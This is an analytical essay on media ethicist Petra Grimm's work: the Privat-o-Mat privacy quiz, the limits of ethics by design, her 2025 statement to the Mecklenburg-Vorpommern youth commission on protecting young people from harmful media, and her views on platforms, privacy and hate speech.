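The Institut für Digitale Ethik's *Privat-o-Mat* is an online quiz about data protection. It presents fifteen situations from everyday digital life and offers several answers to each. At the end, users learn which "data protection type" they are and get advice on protecting their data, according to the quiz's description in a database of teaching materials.

In *Designing and Evaluating an Interactive Learning Technology to Foster Privacy Literacy* (2024), Doria, Grimm and colleagues explain how they designed and tested the technology. They define privacy literacy as forming a personal system of values, so a pupil who knows every setting on her phone could still lack it. The quiz suits this definition because it leaves room for different answers.

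For the evaluation, the researchers surveyed three groups of secondary school pupils in Baden-Württemberg and sorted their responses by content. They found that the quiz enabled pupils to reflect on their attitudes to privacy, especially those who thought they had reflected little before. This is plausible, but those pupils also had the most room to report an improvement. Reflecting on privacy is easier than giving up a popular app, and Doria and colleagues write that lasting changes in behaviour would require other learning tools as well.

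### Who decides when values conflict?

In her part of the DRZE report, Grimm names four limits of ethics by design. People disagree about whether any values are universal, about which values matter for a given product, and about which ethical theory to apply. Team members may also fail to work together.

She answers the objection that values differ between cultures by saying that some concern everyone, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows, even if societies put them into practice differently. Privacy is her example. She wants teams to respect such values without trading them off against one another. It is hard to see how the designers of the overriding car could do that, since the driver briefly loses control if the car intervenes and someone may get hurt if it doesn't. Maurer and colleagues had settled the emergency case before they questioned anyone, writing in their introduction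 that a car able to avoid a threat is "ethically obliged to intervene".

Asking the people affected does not settle such conflicts either. Grimm accepts Kuhnert's objection, which draws on the philosopher Glenn Parsons, that what people say they want in a survey may not be right. If all 24 drivers had rejected the system, it might still have been worth installing for the sake of pedestrians. Grimm admits that research on ethics by design has not adequately explained how to combine the values ethicists derive from theory with those found in surveys.

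Grimm suggests laying out what each ethical theory implies and letting those involved choose between them. This is honest, but it gives a lot of power to whoever takes part in the decision. Germany's Data Ethics Commission went further. Mönig reports that it held that developers alone should not decide which principles to apply and that teams should include those affected where appropriate. Grimm's method uses interviews and scenarios to involve those affected, but she gives them no vote or veto.

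### What can design not fix?

Grimm considers the human factor so great an obstacle that the other three limits hardly matter by comparison. Engineers, lawyers and ethicists differ in character and habits as well as knowledge, and the research literature mostly ignores this. As a remedy, she proposes training in interdisciplinary work and an ethics of communication.

Her list omits a more basic problem. The US-based scholars Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in 2016 that designing values into a system takes for granted that someone will build it. Mönig and colleagues report that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh extended this objection to ethics by design. None of Grimm's five phases includes a decision to abandon the product, and the remedy in the fourth is an alternative design. Mönig argues that teams should keep the option of not using a technology or withdrawing it. It would be easy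 to write that option into the fourth phase, but much harder for a team whose funding depends on the product to adopt it.

Another critic, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, considers the approach paternalistic. In the report's foreword, the series editors Dirk Lanzerath and Aurélie Halsband warn that people may follow a device's guidance and stop making their own moral decisions. Users may not know which values the designers built in. This objection applies much better to a car that overrides its driver, who has no time to object, than to the Privat-o-Mat, whose purpose is to make users think.

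Mönig also reports the concern that companies could use voluntary ethics to prevent binding rules. She insists that voluntary ethics must not weaken the law. Grimm includes legal requirements in the first phase, which helps, but a design team cannot make its competitors obey the same rules.

### Does ethics hinder innovation?

In the report, Mönig answers this charge directly. She describes the European Union's hope that ethics will be a selling point, because AI "made in Europe" would be guaranteed to respect people's rights. She also cites a warning by Austrian technology assessors that such design requirements could create an administrative burden.

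Grimm calls the last phase "innovation optimisation" and describes the ELSI tools as free, automated and quick to use. ELSI-SAT was also meant to make writing grant applications more efficient. The start-ups she interviewed wanted ethics to fit the business planning methods they already knew, and the workbook presents it step by step.

This makes ethics cheaper to do, which is a good reason for a small company to try it. But neither Grimm nor Mönig compares similar projects with and without the method, which would be needed to show that ethical products sell better or reach the market as fast. If screening reveals a serious danger, a delay is worthwhile and means the method has worked.

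## Whom has she advised, and what has she recommended?

According to Franz Steiner Verlag's profile of her, Grimm held formal advisory posts on the research advisory board of the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, and on the HdM's ethics committee. The profile gives no dates or duties for either. A research advisory board usually comments on an agency's research plans and has no part in its investigations, and a university's ethics committee usually reviews studies that involve people. The committee seat is separate from her post as the HdM's media ethics officer. The publisher also lists her as a member of the media ethics section of the German association for communication research, a scholarly society rather than an advisory body.

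Most of her other advice came in talks, interviews and teaching materials. A talk to a regulator is weaker evidence of influence than a seat on its board, because inviting a speaker doesn't commit the regulator to anything. A parliamentary hearing falls in between, because the politicians choose the experts and the questions and then have to produce recommendations. Grimm took part in one in January 2025 for the state parliament of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, in north-eastern Germany.

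### The youth commission in Schwerin

The parliament had decided in January 2022 to set up a commission on young people's lives in the state and what should improve. Thirteen members of parliament and twelve outside specialists sat on it until the summer of 2026, according to the Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's closing brochure, *Jung sein in MV*. They heard 312 experts, and more than 4,500 young people took part in a consultation.

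The hearing on "Medienschutz", the protection of young people from harmful media, took place in Schwerin on 24 January 2025. The agenda, Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Mitteilung* (2025), lists eleven experts, including Grimm, who was to join online. The others include the director of the state's media regulator, a criminal police official and the Hamburg ethicist Judith Simon.

The commission had sent the experts a numbered list of questions. Grimm (2025), in *Stellungnahme zu den Orientierungsfragen an die Sachverständigen zur Anhörung der 33. Enquete-Kommissionssitzung*, answered five of them in writing:

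- What are the main dangers for children and young people in using digital media?
- How can they become more alert to fake news and disinformation, and who should protect them from it?
- How can adults teach and support them in dealing with influence on social media, such as algorithms, political targeting and "challenges" (dares that spread online)?
- What protects them best from cyberbullying?
- How can media education convey values and norms?

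### Five kinds of danger

She sorted the dangers into five groups:

| Group | Her examples |
|---|---|
| Violence | Cyberbullying, unsuitable or disorienting content |
| Manipulation | Disinformation, deepfakes, political targeting, radicalisation, hidden advertising by influencers |
| Loss of control | Breaches of privacy, misuse of data, identity theft |
| Illness | Addiction, lack of exercise, loneliness, feelings of inferiority from constant comparison |
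| Loss of skills through generative AI | Less creativity and reflection, weaker command of text and language |

Violence, Grimm's subject in the 2000s, is now one of five groups of dangers on her list, and AI is another. The list is useful, but she didn't rank the dangers or say how common any of them is. A parliament with a limited budget would want to know, for example, whether identity theft affects one pupil in ten or one in a thousand. She also gave no evidence that chatbots make pupils worse at writing. That worry is reasonable, but by January 2025 pupils had been using ChatGPT for only about two years, too short a time to observe the effect of growing up with it.

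### What she recommended

Grimm said that schools can make young people alert to disinformation, but that platforms are responsible for protecting them from it and should build that protection into their design.

She wanted the school subject that combines computer science and media education to teach young people to form opinions as well as check information. By forming an opinion, she meant putting information into context, assessing it and thinking about the ethical questions it raises, until they can give reasons for their position. For example, a pupil might establish that a photograph of a riot is genuine and still have to ask why somebody is sharing it three years later.

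Grimm argued that the platforms influence public opinion and therefore bear responsibility for their effects on individuals and society. She said they should comply with the law and that somebody should check that they do. She also asked for moderation, competent fact-checking and a working system for deleting content. This part of the statement is a few lines long and doesn't mention a specific law, deadline or penalty. She may have written more about schools because a single German state can change its own curriculum much more easily than it can change TikTok.

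She recommended combining knowledge with stories to counter influence on social media. In her view, pupils should understand how algorithms and targeted advertising work, how one-sided and emotional content distorts their perception, and how peer pressure drives online challenges. But she thought explanation was not enough unless teaching also appealed to their emotions and their own experience. Her suggestions included the Privat-o-Mat quiz, a book of fairy tales about digital ethics, a podcast, and class discussions of moral dilemmas and real cases.

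Her advice on cyberbullying was the most practical. She recommended that schools work out a code of non-violent conduct with their pupils, strengthen pupils' sense of what is wrong, and show victims where to find help, such as juuuport, an online service where young people advise one another. She also recommended that schools appoint trusted contacts, train teachers and bring in media scouts, pupils trained to advise other pupils. In her 2007 survey, hardly any of the young people who had talked about a bad experience online had gone to a teacher. Trusted contacts will only help if pupils are willing to approach them.

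Her answer on values starts from child development. Children can form a moral attitude of their own only once they are able to see things from someone else's position, so the teaching has to suit their age. Grimm named four abilities that young people need:

- an attitude of their own towards digital media, together with critical thinking;
- resilience, which constant comparison with others undermines;
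- competence in privacy, which includes knowing who profits from personal data and what might follow if people stopped valuing privacy;
- the capacity to shape their own use of media, choosing among alternatives.

She did not call for a ban on phones in schools or a minimum age for social media.

### The evidence behind the statement

Grimm based the four abilities on the 2021 study *Werte, Ängste, Hoffnungen* ("values, fears, hopes"), which she published with Michael Müller and Kai Erik Trost. The three researchers drew on people's stories about digitalisation in everyday life. Such stories can reveal conflicts of values, but they can't show that a pupil who acquires the four abilities will be safer or happier.

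On cyberbullying, she cited her research on violence in the media, in which most interviewees supported, or at least understood, the idea that school should be free of violence, including online violence. She didn't say which interviews she meant. If they were the group interviews of 2007 and 2008, they took place before nearly every pupil had a smartphone.

Grimm wrote or co-wrote seventeen of the eighteen sources in the reference list, and the other is a consumer organisation's page about her teaching materials. Ten of the eighteen date from 2010 or earlier. Parliaments invite experts to report on their own work, so citing herself isn't improper, but the commission members couldn't learn from the list whether other researchers agreed with her. She also didn't cite a trial comparing schools that had used her recommended methods with schools that hadn't.

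### Did the commission follow her advice?

*Gutachten, Stellungnahmen und Protokolle*, the list of documents from Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's parliament, includes a short summary of Grimm's statement. The summary mentions the risks of digital media, false information, and the knowledge and skills that young people need, but leaves out her demands on the platforms. The list gives 15 June 2026 as the date for adopting the final report.

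Three weeks earlier, the Social Democrats, the Left, the Greens, the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats had jointly submitted their recommendations for it in Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Jung sein in MV* (2026). Several of the recommendations on schools match hers. The parties wanted to make disinformation, cyberbullying, data protection and the sensible use of AI compulsory topics in teacher training. They also wanted the state to give schools tested models for preventing violence and bullying, and the curriculum to cover both the productive use of generative AI and a critical approach to it.

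These passages don't credit Grimm, and other experts had asked for similar things. At a hearing in April 2025, for instance, a representative of an association in Stralsund also called for more teacher training. The parties agreed with much of her advice on schools, but they may not have adopted it because of her. Grimm had listed generative AI only as a danger to pupils' skills, whereas the parties also wanted schools to make more use of AI tools that analyse and support learning.

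### A value map for social media

Grimm dealt with the platforms more fully in a talk whose undated slides are on the website of the BLM, the authority that regulates private broadcasting in Bavaria. In *Was ist was?*, she starts from the premise that technology is not neutral and uses a "Wertekarte", a map of values, to apply ethics by design to social media.

The map is drawn from the perspective of the people a platform affects. The weight of each value is to be negotiated and agreed, based on existing guidelines, laws and a view of human nature. On human nature, the slides link to three very different books. Immanuel Kant based morality on the dignity of rational persons. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to shape behaviour by changing people's surroundings and thought that ideas of freedom and dignity hindered this. Michael Tomasello, who studies apes and children, traces morality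 back to cooperation among early humans.

An app designer who thinks like Skinner will ask which reward brings users back tomorrow, while one who follows Kant will ask whether users would agree to the design if they understood it. Grimm fears that the large platforms have taken Skinner's approach. Drawing on Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", she describes them as black boxes that modify behaviour so that people use them more and generate more data.

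She asks three things of the companies:

- Autonomy: they should help users decide for themselves how long they stay and what they do.
- Transparency: they should document what they are doing to prevent dependence and ever-increasing use, especially among children and young people.
- Values: they should design both the interface and the content around values.

Users should learn to notice "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure people into a choice, such as a bright "accept all" button next to a grey, barely legible "refuse". They should also know about alternative services and ways to resist, including obfuscation, which means feeding a service misleading data. Politicians and the media should make dark patterns a subject of public debate.

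Documentation would be the easiest of the demands on companies for a regulator to enforce, since an official can ask for a report and read it. Autonomy is the hardest, because a company that sells advertising loses money whenever a user decides to stop scrolling. Such a company and its users will have difficulty reaching a consensus, and the slides don't cover who should decide if they fail.

### Ten commandments and ten guidelines

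Grimm and her students also wrote advice for the general public, the "10 commandments of digital ethics". In an interview for the inspection company TÜV Nord, *Petra Grimm* (2019), she called the first five "absolutely key". They tell people to:

1. reveal as little about themselves as possible;
2. refuse to accept surveillance and the harvesting of their data;
3. doubt what they see online and consult several sources;
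4. step in when others get hurt or bullied;
5. respect other people's dignity and remember that rules apply online too.

By February 2019 the commandments were available in seven languages, and the institute had to reprint them repeatedly. They came as a postcard and as a booklet with an everyday story for each commandment, and juuuport's media scouts made a music video about them. Grimm did not say how many copies were printed. The reprints show that people ordered the postcard, but they don't show whether those people posted less about themselves afterwards.

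The first two commandments are about privacy. Grimm explains why privacy matters in *Was ist digitale Ethik und wozu brauchen wir sie?*, a set of talk slides on the website of the youth protection organisation ajs Baden-Württemberg. She uses four functions of privacy that the American lawyer Alan Westin described in 1967. Privacy protects people from manipulation and exposure, lets them recover from social pressure, gives them room to think over their day, and allows them to confide in somebody they trust. She adds a right to use digital services without personalisation.

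That right would have to bind the providers. The commandments address individuals, who can keep a holiday photograph offline but can hardly stop a school from installing monitoring software, an example from the same slides. Grimm described the commandments to TÜV Nord roughly as a way to start a discussion in class, and they work better for that than as protection.

Grimm's master's students wrote ten guidelines for companies, which she distinguished from commandments. A firm can make them part of its strategy for sustainable development. They cover topics including responsible use of data, fair conditions in digital work, equal opportunities, care, and the assessment of consequences. Grimm did not say how many companies had adopted them.

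### "Ethik macht klick"

The school materials "Ethik macht klick" (roughly, "ethics clicks") are far more detailed than the postcard. The institute produced them with klicksafe, an EU initiative for online safety. Grimm presented the 2021 volume, a 138-page handbook on forming opinions in the digital world, to the commission in Schwerin. The first part gives teachers background, and the second contains twelve projects for pupils from the fourth year of school upwards. Youth workers can also use the handbook.

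The volume follows a "roadmap" of seven steps. Pupils first learn what it means to form an opinion competently, then how to recognise the strategies behind disinformation. The third step covers its effects on young people's political views, and the fourth its consequences for democracy and social cohesion. In the fifth, pupils examine conflicts between values that they may face themselves, such as the choice between loyalty to a friend and telling him publicly that the story he has shared is false. The last two steps are about developing an attitude of truthfulness and the skills to act on it.

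The first two steps teach fact-checking, and the remaining steps, which take the most time in a crowded timetable, make the course one in ethics. Grimm gave the commission no figures on how many schools use the materials or what pupils learn from them.

### Hate speech and the charge of censorship

In her interview with the Goethe-Institut, Grimm said that society had to define standards of behaviour for the digital sphere, as it had for personal contact and the older mass media. At the time, xenophobic comments were spreading on Facebook, and the media were arguing about the photograph of a drowned refugee child that newspapers had printed in September 2015.

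She objected to the word "moral" when asked whether this meant a moral code for the internet, because morals sometimes impose norms without giving reasons. Telling people not to mock the dead is a moral instruction, which becomes ethics when someone explains how mockery affects the bereaved and lets others dispute the explanation.

She acknowledged that many German internet users regarded digital ethics as censorship. She found their wish to defend online freedom understandable, since that freedom was under growing pressure. But she replied that ethics has nothing to do with censorship. In her view, it gives people a basis for discussion from which they can reach a consensus, and the internet could not function without shared norms of communication.

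This is a good defence of ethics as a discipline, since giving reasons for a norm doesn't take away anyone's right to speak, but it is less convincing once somebody enforces the norm. The effective deletion system that Grimm requested in 2025 would remove comments by people who may never have agreed to the consensus. Her argument that communication needs norms also leaves open which ones. A platform that operates in both the United States and Germany can't satisfy both countries, because, as she pointed out herself, Americans tend to protect borderline political comments as free speech while Germans react sensitively to the far right, and the positions are reversed on sexuality.

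Grimm objected to activists publishing the names of people who had posted hateful comments, calling the practice "very problematic". German law already allows prosecution for incitement to hatred, and she argued that Facebook's difficulties in following up such cases didn't entitle people to take the law into their own hands. Leaving punishment to the law protects people from a mob that has picked the wrong name, though it offers less to the target of a cruel but legal comment, which prosecutors can't act on.

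She applied the same reasoning to shocking pictures. Grimm doubted that sharing the photograph of the drowned child was justified, even though those who shared it often hoped to help refugees. She said that pictures stir emotions but can't replace arguments, and that the dead lose their dignity when they become media objects. Seeing such pictures repeatedly also numbs viewers.

She attributed such comments to anonymity and to "empathic myopia", the loss of feeling for how one's words affect somebody who isn't in the room. When the interviewer objected that many Germans were now posting abuse under their real names, Grimm held to her explanation and added that these people believed many others agreed with them. That is plausible, but it means that requiring real names would not stop them. By 2019 she was also distinguishing hate speech from cyberbullying, because organised groups use hate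 speech to intimidate people and destabilise democracy. She wanted legal sanctions against such groups, and she recommended education and the right attitude to address the general loss of compassion online.
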